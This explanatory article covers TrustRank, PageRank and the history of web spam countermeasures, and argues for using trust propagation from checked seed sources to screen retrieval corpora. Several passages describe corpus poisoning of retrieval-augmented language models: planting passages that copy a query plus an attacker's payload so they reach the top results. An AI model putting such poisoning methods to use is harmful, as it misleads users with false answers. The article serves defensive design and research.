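# Trust propagation from seed sites: from web spam detection to screening documents for retrieval corpora

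## Search engines, retrieval corpora and the argument that links them

Trust propagation is a way of judging many items after checking only a few. People mark the good items in a small set of web pages, sites or documents, and an algorithm scores everything else by its connections to that set. The method comes from work against web spam, which consists of pages designed to mislead search engines into ranking them higher than they deserve. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes the best-known form, in which a person approves a small set of "seed" sites and trust spreads from them along hyperlinks.

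Many AI systems now answer a question by fetching passages from a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and giving them to a language model. Someone who gets a false passage into the corpus can change the answer without altering the model. Operators of these systems face much the same problem as search engines did. They must decide which documents to trust when there may be millions of them and nobody can check more than a few by hand.

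### The web graph and PageRank

A search engine has to choose which few of the pages that match a query to show first. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, split this choice into relevance and importance. Relevance is the match between a page's text and the query's words. A classic measure, TF-IDF, multiplies the share of the page that a query word takes up by the rarity of that word in the collection. If "apple" accounts for 6 of the 30 words on a page, its frequency is 0.2; if 4 out of 40 documents contain the word, its rarity is 10, and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for that word. Importance is a property of the page regardless of the query, and search engines infer it largely from links.

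The web graph is a directed graph in which each page is a node and a hyperlink from page q to page p is an arrow from q to p. Several links between the same two pages count as one, and links from a page to itself do not count. Links that arrive at a page are its inlinks, and links that leave it are its outlinks. The nodes can also be hosts (the part of a web address before the first slash) or whole domains, which makes the graph smaller and reduces the computation. The host graph in Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) still has 240.4 million hosts joined by 3.7 billion links. Merging the hosts into domains leaves 118.0 million domains joined by 2.8 billion links.

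PageRank, the algorithm with which Google started, turns this graph into a score for each page. The idea is circular: a page is important if important pages link to it. Gyöngyi and colleagues write the score as

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, N is the number of pages in the graph, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. Page q has ω(q) outlinks, and its score is divided equally among the pages it links to. The decay factor α, which is between 0 and 1 and usually set to 0.85, determines how much of a score comes through links. Every page also receives a small constant, (1 − α)/N, regardless of its links. A page scores high if a person who clicks on random links, but jumps to a random page with probability 1 − α at each step, would land on it often.

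Each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, so a computer starts with a rough guess, applies the formula to all pages at once, and repeats. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a graph of 31 million sites.

Their smallest example has four pages, with links from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 back to 2, and from 3 to 4. With α = 0.85, every page receives a constant 0.15/4, or 0.0375, regardless of its links. Page 1 has no inlinks, so it scores only that constant. The other scores are about 0.134 for page 2, 0.151 for page 3 and 0.102 for page 4. Page 3 ranks first with one inlink, ahead of page 2 with two, because page 2 passes its score undivided to page 3, while page 3 splits its own between pages 2 and 4.

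The free constant is also a weakness, because even a worthless page that nobody links to has a little score to pass on. A spammer can create thousands of such pages and link them all to one target, forming a link farm. TrustRank gives the constant only to approved seed sites, so all trust in the graph starts from sites that a person has checked.

Google still lists link analysis, including PageRank, in its public guide to its ranking systems. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, quotes the company as saying that PageRank has evolved a lot and "continues to be part of our core ranking systems".

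### How a language model uses retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives retrieved passages along with the question it has to answer. These passages can supply information missing from the model's training data, such as recent developments or a company's private files.

A retrieval system does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. The operator collects documents, such as Wikipedia articles, news stories, financial reports or internal manuals. Software splits each one into passages, often about a paragraph long, because most of a long document is irrelevant to any particular question. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers that works like a direction in space. The encoder has been trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors with similar directions.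 The system stores the vectors in an index.

When a question comes in, the system encodes it too, with the same encoder or with a second one trained to match, and compares the result with every stored vector. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The system keeps the k passages with the highest similarity, where k is typically a small number such as five or ten. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, give a compact definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

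R(Q) = the k passages d in the corpus D with the highest σ(E(Q), E(d))

where Q is the question, E the encoder and σ the similarity measure. Some systems match words instead, with refinements of TF-IDF, and hybrid systems merge a word-based ranking with a vector-based one. A second, slower model may then reorder the candidates.

Finally the system places the chosen passages in the model's prompt, together with the question and an instruction P, such as to answer from the passages supplied. The model F produces the answer:

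y = F(Q, R(Q), P)

A search engine ranks pages by both relevance and importance, but the formula for R(Q) measures only relevance, through the similarity σ. A passage from a national health agency therefore ranks below one that a stranger uploaded yesterday if the stranger's text is closer to the question. A system that fetches its passages through a web search engine benefits from that engine's ranking, but a system with its own index has no measure of importance unless its builders add one.

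The corpus is often the part of a retrieval system that outsiders can reach. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) list some routes in *PoisonedRAG*: an attacker can edit Wikipedia, publish a web page for a crawler to pick up, or, as an insider, add a file to a company's own database. A poisoned passage is one that someone places in the corpus to make the system give a false or harmful answer.

### Three points of defence

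A defender can stop a poisoned passage at three points.

Entry screening happens first, before anyone submits a query, and determines whether a document may join the corpus. This leaves time for slow checks, and one decision covers every later query. But future queries are unknown at this stage, so the screener cannot predict which sentence in a document will matter.

At query time, a defence can lower suspect passages in the ranking or remove them from the candidates. It can now compare the question and the competing passages, but perhaps has only a fraction of a second to do so.

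The last opportunity for defence is when the model reads the prompt, which may already contain a bad passage. Defences at this stage are meant to limit the damage, for instance by training the model to discount unreliable sources, or by having it answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

Researchers have studied some of these points far more than others. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 works mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences, and sorts them by the point at which the attack or defence first acts.

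| Point | Attacks that begin there | Defences that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the corpus | 42 | 4 |
| Ranking at query time | 5 | 12 |
| The model's reading | 1 | 21 |

The remaining 16 attacks and 19 defences concern the theft of private documents, which is a separate problem. The gap in the top row is wider than it looks, because two of the four defences trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible after the harm is done, and only the other two deal with admission and the record of origin. Tran and colleagues sort defences into retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback stages, with no stage for admission.

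These counts don't prove that anyone has neglected the right place to defend, because a passage that enters through the corpus can still be stopped at the ranking stage, and a defence there counts in the second row. But Xu and colleagues have another reason for wanting more work upstream. Many of the later defences look for strange wording, weak support from neighbouring passages or an unusual statistical signature. Recent attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus and may show none of these signs. Xu and colleagues recommend relying less on the surface of a passage and more on other signals, including provenance, which means where a document came from and how it arrived.

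### The argument and its four premises

The older work on web spam looks useful here. TrustRank scores a site by its position in a graph rather than by its wording. Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed using the score either in an initial screening, to suggest pages that an expert should examine more closely, or in the ranking, to offset any boost that spam had gained. Those uses correspond closely to screening documents on entry and ranking them at query time. One might therefore check a few hundred sources by hand, let trust spread from them through the connections in the corpus, and admit or rank documents by the result. If that worked, it would catch a false passage even if it was well written.

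The argument for doing so needs four premises.

1. **Good documents seldom vouch for bad ones.** On the web, vouching means linking. Gyöngyi and colleagues call the pattern "approximate isolation" and explain it by motive: spam pages exist to mislead search engines and offer readers little, so people who make good pages have little reason to link to them. For a retrieval corpus, the premise has to hold for whatever takes the place of links.

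2. **The corpus has connections that an attacker cannot cheaply forge.** A spammer can put any link on his own page, but a link from a reputable site to his page normally takes a decision by somebody else. Many corpora contain few hyperlinks or none. There the builder would need a document relation graph, in which the nodes are documents and the edges record citation, shared source, agreement or contradiction, and those edges would have to be just as hard to fake.

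3. **Trust in a source carries over to each passage under its name.** In their experiments Gyöngyi and colleagues scored whole sites, roughly speaking all pages under one host name. A retriever returns single passages. Every passage therefore has to inherit the score of its source, and the name on the passage has to be the true one.

4. **Documents that earn no trust can be dropped or demoted without losing needed evidence.** TrustRank gives a score of zero to any site without inlinks, unless the site is itself a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this tolerable for a search engine, because such sites rank near the bottom anyway. In a corpus, the premise is that the answers people need are also available from documents that do earn trust.

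If premises 1 and 2 hold, the score is informative about sources. Premise 3 carries that information down to the level at which a language model processes text, and premise 4 makes it practical to act on. The hardest case for these premises is a fluent false passage that appears to come from a trusted source.

A web spammer usually wants traffic and so needs a high rank across many searches, whereas someone poisoning a retrieval corpus may need only a few passages to be retrieved for one question. In Zou and colleagues' attack, for example, the attacker picks a question and adds five texts to a database of millions.

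In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a few planted documents reach a retriever's top ten results. They used 623 queries from two public test collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, which hold about 5,200 and 3,600 documents. For each query they added five documents, equal to 0.10 percent of SciFact or 0.14 percent of NFCorpus, each containing the full text of the query followed by an attacker's payload. On SciFact, at least one of the five reached the top ten for every query, whether the retriever matched words, compared vectors or did both (hybrid retrieval). On NFCorpus, this happened for 82 to 99 percent of queries, depending on the retriever. Adding one document was almost as effective as adding five. With hybrid retrieval, the single document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and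 for 89 percent of NFCorpus queries.

The test favors the attacker, who knows the question in advance and copies it in full, which a simple filter can detect. When the attacker had only two random words from a long SciFact question, the success rate under hybrid retrieval fell to 39.5 percent, which is still high given how little the attacker knew. The experiment also covered only retrieval and did not measure how often a model would have repeated the false claim.

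The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe spammers who repeat a few chosen words to win one specific query, and 31 of the 64 attacks that Xu and colleagues collected target future questions or private records that the attacker does not know beforehand. Still, the difference affects what counts as success. A method that clears most of the spam from most result pages helps a search engine greatly. The same method could remove 99 percent of the poisoned passages in a corpus and still fail on the one question an attacker cared about, if the five passages written for it were in the remaining 1 percent.

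## Web spam and the search engines' countermeasures since the 1990s

Search engines had been fighting manipulation for about ten years before TrustRank appeared, and they still are. In a recurring cycle, an engine ranks pages by something it can measure, people who want visitors learn to produce it with little effort, and the engine adds another measurement or gives the old one less weight. In 2000 Andrei Broder, then chief scientist of the search engine AltaVista, named the study of this contest adversarial information retrieval.

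### Repeated words and hidden text

The search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mostly by their words, so a site owner could raise a page's score by repeating a word, a practice called keyword stuffing. If the owner of the 30-word page in the earlier example adds "apple" 30 more times, the word's frequency rises from 0.2 to 36/60, or 0.6, and the page's TF-IDF score triples.

Keyword stuffing makes a page unpleasant to read, so spammers hid the extra words. They made them white on a white background, set the font size to zero or placed them off the screen. Visitors saw a normal page, but the search engine's software read the underlying code and counted every word. Cloaking sends the search engine a different page from the one that visitors get. Google still bans all these practices in its spam policies.

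Spam pages tend to have unusual statistics, so researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn from sites people have labelled as spam or not spam and then label new ones. Gan and Suel built one for their 2007 paper *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure*, using a 2005 crawl of the Swiss web that covered 12 million pages on 239,272 hosts. They labelled about 7,000 randomly chosen sites by hand and found that roughly 4,000 were spam.

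Their program took more than twenty measurements of each site. Some described the text, such as the number of words in a page's title, the average length of its words, and how far a standard compression program could shrink the page (repetitive text shrinks a lot). Others described links and hosting, including the number of hosts that shared an internet address, because spammers often register many domain names. From 1,000 labelled sites, half of them spam, the program learned a decision tree, a branching series of tests on these measurements. About 90 percent of the sites it flagged were spam, and it caught 81 percent of the spam.

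Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. A few large link farms accounted for most Swiss spam, and sites within a farm resemble one another. As Gan and Suel point out, any random split therefore puts members of the same farm in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can do well by recognizing sites from farms it has already seen. Google now has its own machine-learning system for detecting spam, SpamBrain, but has published too little about it to allow a comparison.

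### Links that nobody chose to give

PageRank made keyword stuffing less useful because a page's owner controls its words but not, in principle, the links other people make to it. Spammers responded by building link farms, groups of sites they controlled that linked to the pages they wanted to promote. Simple algebra is enough to calculate how much a link farm can raise a page's PageRank.

Suppose that a spammer owns 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, and that each has a single link, to one target page. Write c for the free constant (1 − α)/N that every page receives. The target then scores c + α · 1,000c, or 851c with α at 0.85. The spammer can do better by linking the target back to all 1,000 pages. If t is the target's score and f the score of each farm page, then

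t = c + α · 1,000f and f = c + α · t/1,000

Solving the two equations gives t = (1 + 1,000α)c/(1 − α²), or about 3,067c. The scores in a graph add up to at most 1, so the average page scores at most 1/N, which is about 6.7c. The target therefore scores at least 460 times the average with no links from outside the farm.

A closed farm like this is also easy to spot. When Gan and Suel looked at sites with more than five outgoing links, they found many spam sites that linked only to other spam and essentially no legitimate sites that did. A second classifier, which also used the labels of neighbouring sites, was more accurate than the first. The linking pattern supports the first premise of the argument for trust propagation, that good documents seldom link to bad ones, but less strongly than it appears to, because a good site that sends a tenth of its links to spam doesn't link *only* to spam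 but still passes trust to it. The labels used to find this pattern also came from the first classifier, not from people.

Spammers next sought links from good sites, and blogs made these easy to get. Anyone could post a link in a comment on a respected blog, and search engines counted it as the blogger's endorsement even though the blogger hadn't put it there.

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005), by Matt Cutts and Jason Shellen, introduced the nofollow attribute as a remedy. Blog software automatically adds rel="nofollow" to any link a visitor creates. The link still works for readers, but Google gives it no credit in ranking. Yahoo and MSN backed the scheme, as did the makers of LiveJournal, WordPress and other blogging tools, so most bloggers needed to do nothing. A post on Google's *Simplified Chinese blog* (2007) confirmed that PageRank excludes these links.

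Nofollow separates links made by a site's owner from links posted by others, which the web graph alone cannot do, so search engines can again assume that the links they count reflect the owner's decisions. It does not detect spam, and although it removed the ranking benefit of comment spam on sites that used it, the spam continued. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* quotes Google's complaint that most comments on its blog for site owners were off-topic or "outright spammy". Posting takes a spammer almost no effort, so even a small chance of a click or an unprotected link may have been enough reason to continue.

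Bought links are harder to deal with because the owner of the good site chooses to add them. Google forbids exchanging money, goods or services for links that pass ranking credit, and it bans excessive link swapping. It allows paid links as advertising if the seller marks them as "nofollow" or "sponsored". Google (2019) introduced the "sponsored" label along with "ugc", for user-generated content. According to a company statement that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, Google now treats all three labels as "hints", so it can decide which links to count.

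The label works only if the seller is honest. Customers who pay for ranking credit have no use for a link that carries none, so a seller who labels it truthfully loses the sale. In *Prediction*, the search consultant Lily Ray (2026) reports that several companies openly sell mentions and places in "best of" lists, usually without a label or disclosure.

### Content farms, Panda and Penguin

By about 2010 the most visible complaint was about content farms, which publish cheap articles in bulk, each written to match a popular search. Their pages contained no hidden text and needed no link farm. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave eHow as an example, and the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011) reported that Demand Media, eHow's owner, produced thousands of articles a day. Such an article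 could do well on relevance, because it was written around the searcher's words, and on importance, because it sat on a large site that had attracted real links. It could therefore rank highly even if it was of little use to anyone.

Google responded in February 2011 with a change that it later named Panda. Google reported in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the change noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States. It lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or added little, and raised the rankings of sites with original research, reporting or analysis. Google did not explain how its software distinguished the two.

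A week before launching its Panda ranking update, Google released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own search results. Panda did not use these choices, yet it demoted 84 percent of the few dozen domains that people blocked most often. Google offered this comparison as a check on Panda. It is fair evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, but it does not show how many useful sites Panda also demoted.

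By April, Google (2011) had extended the change to all English-language users and begun using the blocking data in ranking where it had high confidence, which affected a further 2 percent of American queries. Agreement between Panda and users' blocklists was therefore no longer independent confirmation of Panda's results. According to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011), the change affected 6 to 9 percent of queries in most other languages.

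A second change, known in the industry as Penguin, followed in April 2012. In Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Cutts described it as a demotion of sites that violated the company's existing guidelines. One of his examples was keyword stuffing. The other was a page with outgoing links unrelated to its subject and text that software had "spun", replacing so many words that it no longer made sense. Users might notice the change on 3.1 percent of English queries and 5 percent of Polish ones, because Polish results contained more spam.

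Combining signals makes spam easier to detect. A link to another site or a clumsy paragraph is unremarkable on its own, but a clumsy paragraph full of links to unrelated businesses is much more suspicious. Combining signals also makes detection harder to evade, because a spammer has to fake all of them at once, and fixing one can spoil another. For example, repeating a keyword improves a page's match with a query but also makes the page compress more, which can indicate spam.

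Cutts declined to name the signals behind Penguin because spammers would use the information. Google has mostly kept to that policy, although details sometimes come out in other ways, such as in a 2025 court exhibit on PageRank. Spammers therefore have to experiment, which is slow. A site may drop in the rankings weeks after its owner changed something, along with thousands of other sites, and the owner can only guess at the reason. Part of Panda, for instance, ran offline, and Google added the results to its live ranking at intervals.

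The same secrecy leaves honest site owners guessing and prevents outsiders from measuring how often Google is wrong. Someone who builds a retrieval system can also keep the details of its screening private. But if the system uses a published defence, an attacker can run their own copy and revise a passage until it gets through.

### Borrowed reputations and the 2024 policies

In March 2024 Google released a core update, a broad revision of its main ranking systems, along with three new spam policies. According to Ray, the update took 45 days to roll out, the longest on record.

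Google's policy on scaled content abuse covers the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, including modern content farms where a language model can write the articles. It applies to large amounts of unoriginal, low-value content "no matter how it's created", whether a model wrote it, a program copied it from elsewhere and swapped in synonyms, or a person stitched it together. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote a text, but it must judge the content's purpose and value, which is harder to automate.

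Expired domain abuse works because links point to an address, whoever owns it. When a school or charity lets its domain name lapse, someone else can buy the name and fill the site with casino pages. The old links, which were genuine when people made them, still lead there, and the sale changes nothing in the web graph.

In site reputation abuse, a third party publishes its pages on an established site, usually for a fee, so that the site's reputation raises their ranking. The third party does not need to buy the domain. Google gives the example of a medical site that hosts a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos".

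This works because Google generally presumes that any page, including a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain. Google has relied for years on this presumption, which is the third premise of the argument for trust propagation, that trust in a source carries over to each passage under its name. The presumption was reasonable, since Gan and Suel spot-checked pages from the same site and found that they were usually either all spam or all legitimate. But once a search engine ranks pages higher because of their domain, the owners of trusted domains can rent out space on them.

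Google's enforcement relies partly on human reviewers, who ask whether the host site exercises real editorial control over the pages. They consider whether the pages match the rest of the site in design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility as author or editor, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. If the pages fail, Google can take a "manual action" against them, and the site's owner can ask for reconsideration.

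European publishers objected that the policy systematically disadvantaged them in search results and cost them advertising revenue. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue (medianet, *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission*, 2026). Google agreed to stop manual demotions under the policy from August 30, 2026 for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026).

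For those users, Google may instead treat the rented section as separate from the rest of the domain, so that it ranks on its own merits. The casino page receives no penalty, but it stops benefiting from the trust placed in its host. Google adds that a separated section does not lose the host's ranking signals immediately. This is a useful precedent for a system that assigns trust to whole sources, because a builder can keep a good source while withdrawing its score from one part of it.

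Google has seldom had to choose between accepting a page and deleting it, because it can also demote a site that breaks the rules by a little or a lot. If the evidence is weak, a small demotion does limited harm to an innocent site, which a determined searcher can still find on the second page. Demotion is less flexible in a retrieval system that passes only the top five passages to a language model. A passage that falls from first place to fifth still enters the prompt in full, but one that falls from fifth to sixth is left out for that question.

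### AI answers and brands that rank themselves first

Google now puts a written answer, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. AI Overviews appear on about 80 percent of searches, according to *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026). They draw on web pages much as retrieval-augmented generation does. They give spammers a new target, because a page can now influence an answer that people read without clicking.

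In March 2025, Google defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The current definition also covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in search. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, dates this clarification to May 15, 2026 and notes that it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

Enforcement has also become more frequent. Ray counts four spam updates in 2026 (in March, June, August and September), compared with one in 2025. The September update finished rolling out in October, and a core update followed in November. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares the November update to Panda and advises site owners to look for losses in templated folders and subdomains, where sites often keep mass-produced pages. Ray also reports that Google's Gary Illyes said at a company event in Barcelona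 in the autumn that scaled content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam.

The self-ranking list is the best-measured attempt to influence AI answers. A software company publishes an article on, say, the best survey software and puts its own product first. For their *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works put 18,084 questions about software to six search and AI services. Between 34 and 47 percent of the lists these services cited were self-promotional. Of those, 87 percent ranked the publisher's product first, and only 16 percent clearly disclosed the connection.

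In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray tested whether self-ranking lists get their publishers recommended by Google. She chose 100 queries of the form "best [category] software" and used a commercial database to retrieve the AI Overview for each on April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026. For every answer, she recorded which self-ranking lists Google cited and which brands it recommended. Eighty of the queries produced an AI Overview. The answers cited 323 self-ranking lists and left out the brand that had published the list in 224 cases (69 percent).

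A brand's list often helped its competitors more than it helped the brand. For "best survey software", Google's answer cited two lists by Pollfish, both of which ranked Pollfish first. But it recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform, citing a Pollfish article for all four.

Ray advises companies that have lost search traffic, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her figure also lacks a baseline. The answer recommended the publisher in the remaining 31 percent of cases, which might be far more often than a little-known company could expect without a list. She had repeated the exercise by October and found that answers left out the publisher 83 percent of the time, up from 69 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). The increase is better evidence that Google has changed something than either figure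 alone.

A study by the software company Scrunch of 10,000 web addresses cited in AI answers suggests the opposite. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports that answers citing a brand's own list mentioned the brand 39 percent of the time, against 19 percent in the comparison group, while recommendations rose from 4 to 7 percent. Both results can be true, since most self-ranking lists fail to win a recommendation but publishing one may still improve a company's low chances. Companies whose lists get cited may also have been better known to begin with, which would explain some of the gap.

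Evidence about ordinary search rankings is similarly mixed. Ray saw traffic collapse from about January 20, 2026, at dozens of sites that relied heavily on such lists, and examined more than 40 of them. Many had published hundreds or thousands of these lists alongside masses of AI-written pages, so the lists may not have been the cause. Indig (2026), in *Has Google demoted listicles?*, examined 5.32 million search results rather than sites that had already lost traffic. Lists of all kinds still appeared on 55.1 percent of first pages, and the median vendor list had gained 38 percent in traffic since January, according to Rijo (2026), in *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*. Google may have penalized excessive publishing but not the typical list.

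Ray thinks Google's recommendations depend on what other websites publish about a brand. In the handful of categories she examined closely, the recommended brands generally had links from far more domains than the brands that Google cited but didn't recommend. For "best CRM for small business", the only self-ranking company that Google also recommended was Monday, which has links from about 75,000 domains. This is a correlation among well-known companies, which tend to have more of everything, not just links, and Ray concedes that nobody outside Google can be sure of the reason.

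If she is right, Google's system takes the names of competitors from a list but discounts the author's praise of its own product. A single trust score for the page would have raised or lowered the weight of both kinds of claim.

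## TrustRank: scoring sites by their links from a checked seed set

Most of the search engines' countermeasures look for signs of spam, whereas TrustRank starts from sites that a person has judged to be good. In the early 2000s, search companies employed specialists to find spam pages, which their engines then stopped crawling. The work was slow and expensive. Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted search engines to use each human judgement as evidence about thousands of other sites.

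### What a trust score should mean

Gyöngyi and colleagues represent the human check as an oracle function O, where O(p) is 1 if the reviewer finds page p good and 0 if the reviewer finds it bad. They treat the reviewer as always right, although they admit that judging spam is partly subjective. For example, sites that link to each other repeatedly may have real business together or may be trying to raise one another's rank, and it is generally hard to tell which. Blatant cases, such as a page full of invisible and irrelevant words, are easier to judge.

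Each call to the oracle requires a person to check a page, so most pages are never checked. For those pages, a trust function T estimates the oracle's verdict with a score between 0 and 1. The accuracy required depends on how the score is used, and Gyöngyi and colleagues distinguish three standards.

The ideal trust property requires the score to be a probability:

T(p) = Pr[O(p) = 1]

If 100 pages all score 0.7, a reviewer who checked them would find 70 good and 30 bad. A function like this is very hard to build, so the other two standards are less strict.

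The ordered trust property requires only that the scores put pages in the right order:

T(p) < T(q) exactly when Pr[O(p) = 1] < Pr[O(q) = 1]

Pages that are equally likely to be good must also have equal scores. The scores can otherwise be arbitrary. A page with a score of 0.02 might be almost certainly good, as long as every page with a lower score is less likely to be good. This is enough for a search engine to rank good pages above doubtful ones.

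The threshold trust property concerns a single cutoff, δ:

T(p) > δ exactly when O(p) = 1

Read literally, this means that every good page scores above the cutoff δ and every bad page scores at or below it. Gyöngyi and colleagues explain it as a weaker claim, that a page above δ is good and any other page may be good or bad. The weaker claim suits a system that has to admit or refuse documents, as long as refusing many good ones is acceptable. It doesn't help the system choose between two admitted pages. Ordering pages correctly doesn't guarantee a usable cutoff either, because even the top page might have only a 90 percent chance of being good.

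TrustRank scores add up to at most 1 over the whole graph, so on a large graph most of them are tiny. They are not probabilities and are meaningful only when compared with each other.

### Approximate isolation and fading trust

Without links, a verdict on one page can't be used to judge any other. The "ignorant" trust function, as Gyöngyi and colleagues call it, therefore gives each checked page its verdict and every other page a score of 1/2. Approximate isolation allows better estimates, because if good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that a good page links to is probably good.

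The pattern is only approximate because people who run good sites sometimes link to spam without meaning to, for example through an unmoderated message board or a "honey pot", a useful page that hides links to spam. It also holds in only one direction, since spam pages often link to good ones. TrustRank therefore passes trust only forward along links, so a page gains no trust by linking to respectable sites.

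Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate this with a web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. Page 1 links to page 2, which links to pages 3 and 4, and page 3 links back to page 2. Page 4 links to page 5, the only link from a good page to a spam page. Page 5 links to pages 6 and 7, and page 6 links to page 3.

Suppose a reviewer checks pages 1, 3 and 6, approving the first two and rejecting page 6. A simple rule would give full trust to every page within M links of an approved one. With M = 1 the rule adds page 2. With M = 2 it also adds page 4, so all four good pages have a score of 1 and no spam page does. With M = 3 it also adds page 5, which is spam, so one of its three additions is wrong.

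Trust should therefore fade with distance from the checked pages. One way to do this is dampening, which multiplies the score by a number β below 1 at each link. A seed has a score of 1, a page one link away has β, and a page two links away has β².

The other way is splitting, which assumes that someone is less likely to have looked at every destination when they put 500 links on a page than when they put five. A page with trust T(p) and ω(p) outlinks passes T(p)/ω(p) along each link, and the receiving page sums the trust from its incoming links. If two seeds with trust 1 have two and three outlinks, a page they both link to receives 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6. With dampening as well, it receives β · 5/6.

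Splitting trust among a page's links limits the damage from a spam link on a long, careless page. It is less fair to a librarian who carefully maintains a list of 500 sources. Each source gets as little trust as it would from a careless list of the same length, because the graph doesn't record how carefully someone chose the links.

### Choosing which sites to check

Trust reaches a page only if some chain of links leads there from a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues therefore want seeds from which many other pages are within reach. A page with many outlinks is a reasonable candidate, and a page whose outlinks lead to other pages with many outlinks is a better one. This is the circular idea behind PageRank with the arrows reversed, so they call the method inverse PageRank:

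s(p) = α · Σ s(q)/ι(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum now runs over the pages q that p links *to*, and ι(q) is the number of inlinks of page q. A high s(p) makes p worth a reviewer's time but does not indicate whether p is good.

In the seven-page web, with α = 0.85, page 2 scores highest at 0.136, followed by page 4 at 0.095 and page 5 at 0.086. (Gyöngyi and colleagues print 0.13 and 0.10 for the first two, but the order is the same.) A reviewer with time to check three pages would check these, approve pages 2 and 4, and reject page 5.

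Inverse PageRank can waste a reviewer's effort. For example, if pages 1 and 2 both link to the same three pages, and only page 3 links to a fourth, pages 1 and 2 get the highest scores. A reviewer with time for two pages would check those, and trust would never reach the fourth page. Checking page 3 and either page 1 or page 2 would have let trust reach all four. Finding the best set is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, whereas inverse PageRank takes no longer to compute than PageRank.

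Wide coverage may not be the right aim, because search engine users mostly see the top results, and a trust score is more useful for a prominent page than for one nobody will visit. Gyöngyi and colleagues therefore considered choosing seeds by ordinary PageRank, since prominent pages tend to link to other prominent pages. Inverse PageRank did slightly better in a trial on artificial graphs, and they used it for their main experiment.

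### The formula

TrustRank combines dampening and splitting in one equation:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of all trust scores. T is no longer the trust function but a table of links, called the transition matrix, whose entry for pages p and q is 1/ω(q) if q links to p and 0 if it does not. The list d contains the starting trust: each good seed has 1 divided by the number of good seeds, and every other page has 0. For a single page the equation is

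t(p) = α · Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · d(p)

where the sum runs over the pages that link to p. Dividing by ω(q) splits the trust and multiplying by α dampens it.

The only difference from PageRank is the last term, where d(p) replaces 1/N. When the person who clicks on random links jumps instead of following a link, they now land on a seed rather than a random page. Computer scientists call this a biased PageRank, and a search engine can compute it with small changes to its existing software. The calculation starts from t = d and repeats the formula.

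In the earlier example of a closed farm of 1,000 pages, the free constant c is now zero for every page, so the target's score is also zero, however many pages the spammer adds. The farm can get trust only through a link from a page that already has some.

### The seven-page example

Pages 2 and 4 are the good seeds, so d gives each of them 1/2. With α = 0.85, each receives (1 − 0.85) × 1/2 = 0.075 on every round, regardless of its inlinks. Page 4 also receives half of page 2's dampened score, 0.85 × 0.18/2, or about 0.076, which brings its total to 0.15. Page 5 is page 4's only outlink, so it receives 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.13. Page 5 splits its dampened score between pages 6 and 7, which get 0.05 each.

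The last column of the table gives the scores after someone deletes the link from page 4 to page 5.

| Page | Status | Links to | Trust score | Score without the link 4→5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | good, seed | 3, 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | good | 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 4 | good, seed | 5 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5 | spam | 6, 7 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 6 | spam | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 7 | spam | none | 0.05 | 0 |

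One link from a good page to a spam page is enough to rank a spam page above a good one. Page 5, which is spam, scores slightly higher than page 3, which is good, so any cutoff that admits page 3 also admits page 5. The three spam pages receive about a third of all the trust in the graph, all of it through that link.

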